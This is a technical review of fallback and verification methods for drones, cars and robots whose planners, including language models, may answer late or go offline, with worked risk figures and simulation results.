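In an earlier example, about 0.1% of approved plans were dangerous when the planner was healthy, and about 2.4% when it was faulty. Suppose that one dangerous plan in ten causes an accident during the last 60 seconds. A healthy planner's plan adds 0.0001 to the risk of flying home, bringing it to 0.00116, which is still lower than the 0.002 risk of landing at once and waiting 1,800 seconds. A faulty planner's plan adds 0.0024, which raises the risk of flying home to about 0.0035 and makes it much worse than landing.

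The prepared pad is less exposed because the drone follows the plan for only 20 seconds. If the danger is spread evenly along the route, the risk of flying to the pad rises from 0.00034 to about 0.0011. The drone should then land at once if it expects to wait five minutes, but fly to the pad if it expects to wait half an hour.

Mission-abort research seems at first to conflict with this. Sun and colleagues find that midway through some missions, the best policy is to abort only when the suspicion of a defect is moderate. If the machine is almost certainly about to fail, it should continue, because it would probably fail on the way to safety too.

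This result concerns defects in the machine, such as a failing motor, which remain whether the drone stops or continues. A drone can avoid a defect in its plan by abandoning the plan. Strong suspicion of the plan is therefore a reason to stop, while strong suspicion of the motor may be a reason to use the little flying time left to reach the best available place to land. If the same faulty planner also prepared the backup manoeuvre, stopping no longer avoids the planner's defects, so the manoeuvre should come from another source.

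### Many machines at once

When an outage stops a whole fleet, each machine's wait depends on the others, so landing at once could be safer than flying home for a single drone but riskier if every drone does it. Suppose one crew needs ten minutes to collect each drone that has landed on unprepared ground. A single drone waits 10 minutes, and landing at once carries a risk of 0.0008, less than flying home. With two drones, the average wait is 15 minutes and the average risk is 0.0011, about the same as flying home. With ten drones, the average wait is 55 minutes and the average risk is 0.0035, more than three times that of flying home.

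Flying home is better for the fleet only if the home base has room. If the drones must queue in the air, each one's T grows, and long queues add much more risk because the aT²/2 term rises with the square of T. If one faulty model wrote every plan, a single outage could also cause several accidents, although the expected number of accidents is the same as if the faults were independent.

Levitin and Finkelstein (2026), in *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system*, analyse two machines that can't both be rescued at the same time. They give the example of two delivery drones with one technician, who has to guide each one down by hand. Their calculations use a similar case, in which hackers attack two computers processing the same data and there is only one channel for moving the data to safety.

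When losing a computer's data was at most a tenth as bad as failing the task, the best policy was never to abort. When it was nine-tenths as bad, the best policy was to abort after the first attack, but only during the first 26% of the task. Slower rescues shortened this period because they left the data exposed for longer and made the other computer wait.

Levitin and Finkelstein found that with two unequal computers, the best policy sometimes allowed only one to abort. This suggests that the machines in a fleet shouldn't always follow the same rule. The drones nearest home could finish their plans while those over clear ground land, leaving the crew fewer to collect. But only one of the two computers had to finish, so giving them different rules had less downside than it would in a fleet where each drone has its own inspection. The attacks in their study also struck each computer independently,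 whereas a shared planner outage would affect the drones together.

There is little practical experience to check these results against. Rodrigues and colleagues found few models of machines that fail from a common cause, and no evidence that anyone uses mission-abort policies in practice. A designer should treat the fleet calculation as a reason to simulate the actual site, with its own crews and pads.

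### Conditions that favour each policy

The model can also cover handing over to a simpler onboard planner. If that planner could keep the route up to date, *a* would fall to zero and the risk of flying home would fall from 0.00106 to 0.0007, plus whatever risk the planner's own mistakes add. The table compares this option with the other three, using the drone's figures where they apply.

| Condition | Policy it favours | In the drone example |
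|---|---|---|
| The wait is short and the ground below is clear | Move to a safe state now | A wait under 140 seconds, or under 860 if there is no prepared pad |
| The last plan is suspect, but the machine is sound | Move to a safe state now | A five-minute wait after a faulty planner's plan |
| The surroundings change quickly | Move to a safe state now | A high value of a |
| A prepared place is close | Continue to the next safe stopping point | Up to 31 seconds away for a five-minute wait, or 97 for half an hour |
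| Nobody can predict how long the outage will last | Continue to the next safe stopping point | A pad with negligible waiting risk |
| The plan is almost complete | Finish the approved plan | The last 9 seconds before the home pad |
| The wait is long and there is no prepared place on the way | Finish the approved plan | A wait over 860 seconds |
| An immediate stop would endanger people | Continue to the next safe stopping point, or finish the plan if there is none | A crowded yard below |
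| Many machines share one recovery crew | Finish the approved plan, if the destination has room | Three or more drones with one crew and no prepared pad |
| Onboard software can handle the rest of the route | Hand over to the simpler planner | A value of a close to zero |

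## Approving only plans that end in a safe state

The choice between stopping and continuing is easier if every approved plan is a committed trajectory, meaning one that already ends in a safe stop. While the planner is working, each new plan that passes the check replaces the previous one. If no approved replacement arrives, the machine finishes its current plan, including the backup manoeuvre at the end. It can do this without detecting that the planner is offline or working out why no replacement has arrived.

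These methods come from research on drones and driverless cars that didn't use language models. They suit an LLM planner because they don't depend on how the planner works or on whether its plans are safe.

### What makes a plan valid

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods of this kind using one set of terms. To apply these terms to the inspection drone in the short-leg setting, let x be the drone's distance along its 60 m of checked path and v its speed.

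- The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule. Here, that means x ≤ 60.
- The *backup policy* is a fixed control rule that brings the machine to a place where it can wait. The drone's policy is to brake at 4 m/s² and hover.
- The *terminal set* contains the safe states in which the backup policy can hold the machine. For the drone, these are hovers anywhere on the checked path.
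- The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the terminal set in a given time without leaving the safe set. For the drone, this means x + v²/8 ≤ 60, so at 8 m/s it must not have passed 52 m.
- The *switching time*, T_S, is how long the machine follows the planner's path before the backup policy takes over.

A *candidate trajectory* follows the planner's path for T_S seconds and then the backup policy for T_B seconds. It is valid if it stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the terminal set. For the drone, switching to the backup policy after 6 seconds is valid because the drone would stop at 56 m, but switching after 7 seconds is not, because the drone would stop at 64 m.

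### The gatekeeper algorithm

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, place a checking program between the planner and the controller. Each time it runs, it does the following:

1. It takes the machine's current state and the planner's latest path.
2. It simulates a set of candidates with different switching times, from zero up to a chosen search horizon, T_H.
3. It checks whether each candidate is valid.
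4. It commits to the valid candidate with the latest switch.
5. If no candidate is valid, it keeps the previous commitment.

The search is fast because the program only has to simulate each candidate, not find the best trajectory. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, the search took an average of 10.9 milliseconds, or 1.3 milliseconds when the program checked the candidates in parallel.

The last step leaves the machine with its previous commitment, including the stop, whether the planner sends nothing or sends a path with no valid candidate. The machine needs to start with a valid commitment. A drone on the ground has one, which is to stay there, so it shouldn't take off until its first plan has passed the check.

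Choosing the latest switch keeps the machine on the planner's path for as long as possible, but any valid candidate passes the same safety test. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) lets the designer choose between valid candidates with a cost function. This could help in the whole-route setting, where the latest-switch rule would commit the drone to the home pad, 60 seconds away, even though the earlier figures showed a lower risk for landing at the prepared pad after 20 seconds. The drone could instead commit to landing at the prepared pad unless it receives a new approval before it gets there. With a working planner, it would nearly always receive one and fly past the pad.

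Agrawal and Panagou also calculate an upper limit on how much worse a commitment performs than the best safe trajectory. The limit assumes that the cost function is zero for following the planner's path exactly, so it wouldn't apply to a cost function that counts the risk of flying on.

### Two flights from the same commitment

Suppose the short-leg drone has just committed to fly at 8 m/s for 6.5 seconds and then brake. Those 6.5 seconds are all the time it has to detect an outage and decide what to do. The table shows one flight in which the next leg arrives after 5 seconds and adds 60 m of checked path, and another in which nothing arrives.

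| Time | New leg arrives at 5 seconds | No new leg arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Committed to brake at 52 m and hover at 60 m | The same |
| 5 s | At 40 m, commits to brake at 112 m and hover at 120 m | At 40 m, keeps its commitment |
| 6.5 s | Passes 52 m at full speed | Starts to brake at 52 m |
| 8.5 s | Passes 68 m | Hovers at 60 m |
| 14 s | Starts to brake at 112 m, unless another leg has arrived | Still hovering at 60 m |

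If a leg arrives at 5 seconds but leads into a crane, the drone behaves as in the right-hand column. A good leg that arrives at 7 seconds is late but still usable, because the program can build new candidates from the drone's state at that time, when it is at 55.5 m and has slowed to 6 m/s.

In the first flight, the drone would start to brake at 5.25 seconds to keep the 10 m reserve for wind and position error. That leaves only a quarter of a second to check the new leg.

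### Why a check of a few seconds can be enough

The program checks only T_S + T_B seconds of motion, or 8.5 seconds for this drone, but Agrawal and Panagou prove that a valid candidate stays safe at all later times too. The machine ends the checked period in the terminal set, and the backup policy keeps it in that set, which lies entirely within the safe set.

The proof then proceeds by induction. A machine that starts with a valid commitment always has one, because at each step it either keeps its current commitment or replaces it with another valid one.

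The proof holds only if the machine can stay in the terminal set indefinitely, and a hovering drone can't. Its commitment is safe only while the battery lasts, unless the backup policy also includes a landing.

Another solution is to include the resource in the check. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, simulated a fixed-wing drone that navigated by camera without satellite positioning. Its position error grew by 3% of the distance it flew and returned to zero at certain landmarks. The error limit was 9 m, so the drone could fly up to 300 m between landmarks. It couldn't hover, so its safe state was a circular orbit around a landmark, and every candidate plan had to reach such an orbit before the error exceeded the limit.

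The drone had no map of the landmarks or visual features between its start and its goal. It turned back several times as it mapped the area but eventually reached the goal within its limits. When the researchers lowered the limit to 5 m, or about 167 m of flight, it kept flying out and back without reaching the goal. It never broke a safety rule, but the simulation didn't include a battery, which a real drone would eventually drain by flying this way. The operator would therefore need an alarm for a machine that is safe but making no progress.

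### Obstacles that move

Cherenson and colleagues assume that the area known to be safe can only grow. If a crane swings into a corridor that the checker has approved, that assumption is false and the proof no longer holds. They leave moving obstacles to future work, but driverless-car researchers have studied them in detail.

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* applies the same idea to road vehicles. A car's ordinary planner produces an intended motion that avoids the places other road users will most likely go. The verification software then works out everywhere they could go without breaking traffic law. It keeps the intended motion up to the last point from which a safe way out is still certain to exist, and attaches a *fail-safe trajectory* that starts there. If the software can't find a new fail-safe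 trajectory, the car follows the previous one.

The software tries braking first and swerves into another lane only if braking isn't enough. To keep the car safe after the checked period, the fail-safe trajectory must end in a state such as a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, this distance is:

v²/2a − w²/2b + vδ

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, w and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the car's reaction time. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s behind another at 10 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the car needs a gap of 12.3 m.

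Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration commands. The random commands are a useful test for LLM planners, because a failing planner could also send nonsense. They also measured how often the method intervened in recorded urban traffic and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested a similar safety layer in urban traffic. *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the team's university, the Technical University of Munich, reports that the layer prevented accidents in simulation without reducing driving performance, and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers, and vehicles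 in recorded traffic can't react when the test car stops unexpectedly.

The guarantee covers only the behaviour the software predicts, which is mainly legal. The Cruise accident began with another driver's collision, which a prediction limited to legal motion wouldn't include. The method also ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A stop in the middle lane of a motorway could therefore pass the check, unless the designer accepts only stops in designated places.

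Pek and Althoff reply that the prediction can adapt when a particular road user misbehaves. They add that after a collision, the software could show that someone else had broken the rules. This would help settle who was at fault but wouldn't protect the passengers.

Road users whom the sensors can't detect make the prediction harder. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a car that follows an optimistic plan only if it also has a fallback that is safe wherever other road users could be by the time the car needs it. The guarantee holds only if the software's estimate includes every place they could be. In practice, the paper uses traffic rules to narrow the estimate, so the guarantee again depends on people obeying those rules.

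These estimates grow quickly with time, so a slow backup manoeuvre is harder to approve. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) warns that if the emergency braking is too gentle, the car will drive too cautiously, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. If the inspection drone braked at 2 m/s² instead of 4, it would take four seconds to stop instead of two and would have to start braking at 5.5 seconds.

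The drone has the same problem with people on foot. Somebody walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 13 m during an 8.5-second commitment, so to stay 5 m away from people, the drone can commit only when nobody is within about 18 m of its path. During a seven-minute hover, the same person could walk 630 m, so no practical clear area would be large enough. The designer has to make the hover safe in another way, for example by keeping the drone well above head height.

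### Stopping when it would be safer to continue

All these methods accept or reject a plan based on whether the machine could carry out its backup manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues point out that this test can interrupt a plan that would have been safe to continue. How often this happens depends on which switching times the software tests.

*Model predictive shielding* tests only one switching time. At each update, it checks whether the machine could safely follow the planner for one more interval, typically a fraction of a second, and then switch to the backup policy. If not, it switches at once. This is the same as gatekeeper with a single switching time, so gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

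Suppose a railway line crosses the drone's path between 20 and 35 m, and the drone may fly over the line but not hover above it. With model predictive shielding, the drone brakes at about 12 m and stops just before the line, because braking a moment later would leave it hovering above the track. Gatekeeper can also check braking points from 27 to 52 m, all of which would bring the drone to a hover beyond the line. It selects 52 m, so the drone crosses the line without stopping.

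The search horizon must be long enough to find that option. At 12 m, the drone is almost 1.9 seconds from the first acceptable braking point beyond the line. If gatekeeper searched only one second ahead, it would also stop the drone before the railway. Kim and colleagues warn that testing too few switching times within the horizon can cause the same problem.

*Backup control barrier functions* adjust the planner's commands instead of switching between two policies. The software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin at any point in it. It then picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies a set of conditions designed to ensure:

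dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α limits how quickly the margin h may shrink, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. The machine may therefore slow down or turn slightly without ever carrying out the backup manoeuvre. After the planner goes offline, the software can keep adjusting commands from a stored path until the path runs out. The designer has to specify what happens then, and the backup policy is an obvious choice.

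Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in two simulations. In one, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could shelter in a recess at the side. In the other, a car drove in a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to move to another empty lane. Another vehicle was moving in the lane between the two.

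| Average of five trials | gatekeeper | Model predictive shielding | Backup control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time following the ordinary controller | 87.5% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | Yes | No | No |
| Highway: time following the ordinary controller | 100% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then went on to the goal, while the other two methods kept sending it back to the recess. On the highway, those two methods made the car change lanes when its own lane was clear. Panagou worked on both gatekeeper and this review, and the scenarios illustrate a known weakness of the other two methods. The scenarios show that the problem can be serious, but not how often it would arise in ordinary use.

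Accepting later switches also has a drawback. Between 12 and 27 m, the inspection drone would stop above the railway if it braked immediately. If something unexpected appears ahead during those 1.9 seconds, its only checked option is to continue. Model predictive shielding would have avoided this situation by stopping the drone earlier.

### Several aircraft

Committed trajectories also help when many machines lose the same planner. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), a leader aircraft follows a path that a planner computed before the flight, and the others fly in formation around it. Each follower checks its candidate trajectories against the committed trajectories of all the other aircraft. Its backup is to join the leader's path at a safe distance from any other aircraft on it.

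If the planner and the network both fail, every aircraft still has a committed plan that the software has checked against the other aircraft's plans. They can all finish their flights without negotiating, which is safer than having each one improvise a route to the same pad.

In 100 simulated flights using gatekeeper, a leader and two followers passed among 25 randomly placed cylinders without a collision. An optimiser that repeatedly planned a short distance ahead avoided collisions in 68% of flights, and a control barrier method without a backup manoeuvre in 22%. The aircraft using gatekeeper strayed an average of 6.3 m from their places in the formation, compared with 4.3 m for those using the optimiser.

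Agrawal and Panagou got similar results in an earlier simulation with 24 no-go zones, although they didn't check for collisions between aircraft. Gatekeeper was the only method that kept all the aircraft out of the zones. It needed 3.6 seconds of computing for the whole flight, compared with 303 seconds for an optimiser.

The guarantee for several aircraft assumes that every message arrives without delay and that only one aircraft changes its commitment at a time. An outage could break the first assumption, because if the network fails just after one aircraft adopts a new commitment, the others may still be relying on its old one. A designer could require each aircraft to wait for the others to confirm a change before acting on it. Vielmetti and colleagues haven't tested this, and they describe their work as a proof of concept.

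They also flew three small quadcopters through a narrow gate five times without a collision. A computer had calculated the trajectories beforehand, so the tests show that real aircraft can follow such trajectories, but not that the aircraft can calculate them in flight. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou had earlier tested the original algorithm on a single quadcopter that detected obstacles as it flew, which is closer to what the inspection drone would have to do.

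### Errors and hazards outside the model

A valid commitment can still be unsafe if the model used to check it is wrong. With the heavier camera from the earlier example, a drone that brakes at 52 m would stop at 62.7 m, outside its checked path, although the 10 m reserve would cover this error. The original version of gatekeeper can allow for disturbances such as wind if the designer knows their maximum size. Pek and Althoff suggest treating obstacles as larger than they are, in case the car doesn't follow its trajectory exactly.

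Sensor errors are harder to cover. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range and leaves noisy ones to future work. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, allows for uncertain measurements. A margin can account for a distance reading that might be wrong by half a metre, but not for a power cable that the camera doesn't detect.

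The safe set can also omit a hazard. The drone's state contains its position and speed but not gas levels, so a gas leak on the path wouldn't make any candidate invalid. A partial solution is to use safety rules that a program can check even if no simple formula describes them. For example, Cherenson and colleagues required their drone to keep at least eight visual features in view, which a program can check by counting. The check could use a gas reading or a weather warning in the same way.

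This helps only with hazards that somebody has anticipated and a sensor can detect. For other hazards, a system called AESOP keeps several recovery plans available while a slow language model chooses between them. Without the model, the drone has to rely on its execution monitor and plan expiry to trigger the backup manoeuvre early. On most of the short leg, the drone can brake as soon as the manoeuvre is triggered, but if that happens just before the railway line, it may have to fly on for almost two seconds before braking.

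## Planning for a language model that answers late or never

A language model can often recognise a hazard that nobody planned for, such as a fire on the landing pad, and choose a better response than braking to a hover. But it takes seconds to answer, while the machine keeps moving. Researchers at Stanford University and the chip company NVIDIA designed AESOP to cope with that delay.

### Several recovery plans with the same beginning

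*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system with three parts. The first is a fast onboard anomaly detector. It turns a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation. If none of them is similar enough, the detector raises an alarm.

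The alarm starts the second part, a slow language model that decides whether the drone can carry on or should go to one of several *recovery regions*. These are places where the drone can safely stay, such as another landing site.

The third part is a controller that makes sure these options still exist when the answer arrives. At every step, it plans a normal trajectory and one recovery trajectory for each region it is keeping available. Let u₀(k) be the normal plan's command k steps ahead, and uᵢ(k) the command in recovery plan i. Each recovery plan must reach its region within T steps, and the commands must follow two rules:

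- uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) for every recovery plan i
- uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for every pair of recovery plans i and j, throughout the first K steps

The first rule requires the drone's next normal move to also be a valid first move in each recovery plan. The second requires all the recovery plans to be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest the designer expects the model to take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared steps while it waits. If one landing site is on the left and the other on the right, the drone might continue straight ahead and slow down, because turning left at once could put the right-hand site out of reach.

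The controller reduces both K and T by one at each step while it waits. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes normal flight or follows the recovery plan the model chose. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm if it had at least one workable recovery plan at the start.

The proof doesn't guarantee that more than one region will be in reach at a given moment. If only one is, the model can choose only between that region and carrying on. In the researchers' tests, however, several simple options stayed available throughout.

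### The simulated flights and the real delays

Sinha and colleagues tested the controller in 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. The quadrotor had four possible recovery regions: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. The researchers set K to 1.5 seconds and the planning horizon T to 4 seconds, and compared AESOP with two simpler controllers.

| Controller | What it did while waiting for the model | Reached the region the model chose |
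|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | Flew on, and looked for a recovery plan only after the answer | 15% |
| Earlier Stanford method | Flew on, updating its recovery plans as it went | 23% |
| AESOP | Followed the shared section of its recovery plans | 100% |

The middle row shows that having recovery plans isn't enough. That controller always had some, but by the time the answer arrived, they often led to different regions from those the model had considered. The 100% is less surprising, because the simulation assumed that every answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds, and the proof guarantees success under that assumption.

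The assumption of 1.5 seconds was optimistic for GPT-4, the best model they tested. They based it on another team's report of short, chat-style exchanges with GPT-4. When they measured GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, it took a mean of 18.88 seconds, more than four times the planning horizon. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much faster but made more mistakes. The error rates below come from a separate test on written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter.

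| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 3.10 s | 18.88 s |
| Dangerous anomalies it missed | 18% | 11% |
| Harmless anomalies it treated as dangerous | 28% | 10% |
| Distance the inspection drone flies at 8 m/s in the mean time | 25 m | 151 m |

In the short-leg setting, the inspection drone would run out of checked path long before GPT-4 answered, so it would have to brake to a hover and wait. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so its shared section would have to be an orbit or a long stretch of clear air.

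These results are from 2024, and models have become faster. Ramos Silva and Burke's more recent main trials had median delays of about three seconds or less, although issuing a flight command is a different task from judging an unfamiliar hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026), on a system for driverless cars, still reports a delay of seconds for a recovery decision. A designer should therefore measure K with the actual model, prompt and network.

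For their tests on a real quadrotor, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries and set K, the time limit for an answer, to 4.3 seconds, longer than 95% of the response times. They also lengthened the planning horizon to 10 seconds and kept the drone below 1 m/s. No answer was late during the flights, but there were only a few test scenarios. With a limit set this way, about one alarm in 20 would get a late answer even when the service was working normally.

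### Adding a default for the missing answer

The proof covers only answers that arrive within K steps. If none has arrived by then, the shared section of the recovery plans ends and the plans start to diverge. There may then be no command that keeps every region within reach, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing the next one. Sinha and colleagues leave timeout handling for future work.

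The algorithm could be adapted to handle a missing answer, although the paper doesn't test this. The designer would choose a default recovery region, and the controller would treat K steps of silence as if the model had chosen that region. The controller would then always have an answer in time, so the same proof should apply. The drone would reach the default region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, whether the model was slow, offline or withdrawn.

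A default region works only if it is among those the controller was keeping within reach when the alarm began. The designer can require the default to always be available, which may restrict where the drone can fly, or supply a ranked list of regions and have the controller take the highest-ranked one available. Once the drone has started towards the default, the software should ignore a late answer unless it can confirm that the drone can still reach the newly chosen region.

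One of the real flights shows why the default needs careful thought. The drone normally landed on a red box, and its recovery options were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. In this flight, other drones were already on both boxes. The model sent the drone to the holding zone, but a fixed default of landing on the blue box would have caused a collision. The holding zone would have been the better default in that flight, with a second timer to make the drone land somewhere before its battery ran low.

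Continuing the normal flight would be a poor default, since the alarm means the scene is unlike those in which the drone is known to be reliable. But treating every alarm as dangerous would cause many unnecessary diversions. In most of the experiments, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations would exceed it, and relied on the language model to dismiss these false alarms. During one real flight, for example, a keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, and the model correctly let the drone land. If the model had been offline, the default rule would have sent the drone to the holding zone.

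AESOP calls the model only after an alarm, so an outage could go unnoticed for most of a flight. A short test query every few seconds would reveal it earlier. The drone could then head for a prepared pad before any alarm, or at least skip the wait for the model's answer when an alarm occurred.

### Preparing the fallback while the model still works

AESOP chooses from recovery regions that the designer has defined. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a later system from some of the same researchers. FORTRESS finds recovery regions during normal operation. It runs its slow models in advance, so the machine doesn't need to wait for the models in an emergency.

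Every so often, the system gives a vision-language model a camera image and a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. The model marks suitable points in the image. The system then uses depth measurements to convert these points into 3D positions, which it stores as possible destinations.

Another model lists the kinds of danger that the surroundings might contain, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. For each danger, the software calculates how far its embedding is from those of known safe scenes, and sets a threshold that nearly all the safe scenes exceed. The hazard score of a new place is:

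hazard score = threshold − distance from the danger

A positive score means the place is unusually close in meaning to that danger. In one example, the software accepted a ladder but flagged a person standing on one as a possible worker injury, though it had no record of such an accident.

When a separate monitor triggers the fallback, a conventional path planner looks for a route to one of the stored destinations. It tries to minimise the highest hazard score anywhere on the route, counting physical obstacles as well. If the best route still has a positive score, the planner tries another destination.

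Ganai and colleagues compared these scores with the judgements of slower reasoning models. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hazards a method catches and the share of safe descriptions it accepts.

| Data | Best result with embeddings | Best result with a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenes for a boat | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Written scenes for a road vehicle | 0.90 | 0.86 |
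| Data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction | 0.90 | 0.87 |

A different embedding model did best on each dataset. On the data from the real robot, the other two scored only 0.73 and 0.66, so a designer can't assume that a model chosen on written examples will work on a particular machine. The averages also don't separate missed hazards from false alarms, a difference that matters for safety. The best embedding model caught 82% of the hazards in the robot's data, while the reasoning model o4-mini caught all of them but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe descriptions.

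FORTRESS can help during an outage only if its emergency software doesn't use the failed service. Two of the three embedding models came from Voyage AI and OpenAI, which normally provide them over the internet. A robot that has to send scene descriptions to either company would lose its hazard scores if it lost its connection. Developers can run the third model, Qwen2, on their own hardware, and it did best on the real robot's data.

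The stored destinations also go out of date. If the inspection drone's vision-language model goes offline and the drone flies on for 30 seconds, its newest destination may be 240 m behind it, and somebody may have walked onto the spot. The software should store the time of each image and remove destinations that the drone no longer has enough charge to reach. It also has to check the remaining destinations with the onboard sensors, because Ganai and colleagues found that the model sometimes suggested points near people or cars, or in spaces too tight for the drone.

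In the whole-route setting, the operator could do most of this work before take-off by storing destinations along the entire route and having a person approve them. The drone would then have a default destination to use if AESOP's answer was missing at any point in the flight.

### Asking from a place where the answer can arrive

A robot can avoid some late answers by sending its requests from a better place. Liu and colleagues developed a method for choosing where a simulated ground robot should send each request for waypoints to a cloud model. The robot must have enough signal there to upload its camera data, and before its current path ends, it must reach another place with enough signal to download the answer.

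The software first estimates how long a request will take:

request–response window = upload time + download time + expected model time + margin

After each answer, the robot updates how long it expects the model to take, giving the latest response time a weight of 30%. It then adds a margin that grows with recent prediction errors. If answers have always taken 6 seconds and one takes 9, the expected time rises to 6.9 seconds and the margin rises from zero to 1.6 seconds, so the robot allows about 8.5 seconds for the next answer.

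Next, the software searches a map of signal strength for points ahead of the robot that don't require too long a detour. It keeps a point only if the answer should arrive at least half a second before the robot leaves the last place where it could download the answer. Of the remaining points, it picks the one that adds the least travel time. While waiting for the answer, the robot avoids areas of weak signal and slows down if it would otherwise reach its waypoint too early.

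Upload time can depend heavily on where the robot sends its request. At −84 dBm, the weakest signal at which the method allows a request, the researchers' formulas give about 8.6 seconds to upload a 5 MB observation. Adding 6 seconds for the model brings the total close to the 15-second timeout. At −75 dBm, the upload takes about a tenth of a second, and the robot typically sent its requests from places with roughly this signal.

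Liu and colleagues ran the method 55 times at each of three waypoint spacings, using signal measurements from a real building. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Method | Waypoints 5 m apart | 5.5 m apart | 6 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the request point | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Same method without choosing the point | 65.5% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Ask at least 10 seconds apart | 78.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
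| Stop at each waypoint and ask | 41.8% | 32.7% | 34.5% |

With the full method, an average of 0.14% to 0.69% of requests failed, depending on the spacing. Without the step that chooses the request point, 14% to 19% failed. A robot that stopped before asking often stopped where the signal was too weak, and asking again from the same place didn't help. A safe state for a cloud-planned machine should therefore have a reliable connection as well as room to wait, or a brief loss of signal may become a long outage.

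The results probably overstate how well the method would work in a real building. The robot planned with the same signal map that the simulator used for its radio, and the simulation didn't include people walking through the corridors or an overloaded network. The simulated model always answered after about 6 seconds, so the experiment didn't test a server outage. During an outage, the robot would hold at its next waypoint however well it had chosen its request point. Liu and colleagues leave a local fallback for cases where no suitable request point exists to future work.

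A faster machine also has less choice about where to send its request. The slow ground robot can spend much of each leg looking for a good signal. If the model took 6 seconds to answer, the inspection drone in the short-leg setting would have to send its request within the first half second of each leg, wherever it was, to get an answer before it had to brake. Longer legs or a faster model would help the drone more than a signal map.

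### Searching for a way round, then braking

*AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model when a car's ordinary driving software has no acceptable plan. A rule-based program checks each proposed trajectory for collisions, drivable space, lane keeping and progress. If it rejects them all, the model chooses a manoeuvre from a prepared list that includes braking, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle. Ordinary software works out the exact path, and the same program checks it. If the program rejects the path, the model receives the reasons and can choose again, up to a limit of three model calls per search. If the search fails, the car brakes.

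The simulated tests on a set of unusual road situations included versions without the manoeuvre search. All rows below use the same driving software.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| Add the checks, and brake if no plan passes | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Also improve the detection of people and objects | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Same, but try a random manoeuvre before braking | 73.0% | 21.0 |
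| Same, but let Claude Opus 5 choose and revise the manoeuvre | 83.4% | 14.5 |

The third and last rows give a rough comparison of stopping and continuing. With the model's help, the car succeeded on about nine more routes in every 100 but also had nine or ten more collisions, because it drove around obstacles instead of waiting behind them. If a collision is much worse than an unfinished trip, braking is the better policy in this simulator. A comparison for real roads would also have to include the stopped car's effects on the traffic behind it, which the simulator's collision count only partly covers.

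The braking version only partly tests an outage, since the improved detection could also use a vision-language model. If an outage removed that model too, the results might be closer to the second row, which has fewer successful routes than the third and nearly twice as many collisions.

The final braking also seems less well supported than the manoeuvres before it, because the program checks each candidate manoeuvre before the car follows it but falls back on braking when the candidates have failed. The stated criteria for accepting a trajectory don't require it to end in a prepared stop, whereas gatekeeper would. The car might therefore begin its search without enough room left to brake, and a model that takes several seconds to answer could make this worse. A designer could combine the two approaches by starting a checked stop as soon as the ordinary plans fail, and letting the model's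 answer replace it only if that answer arrives in time and passes the check.

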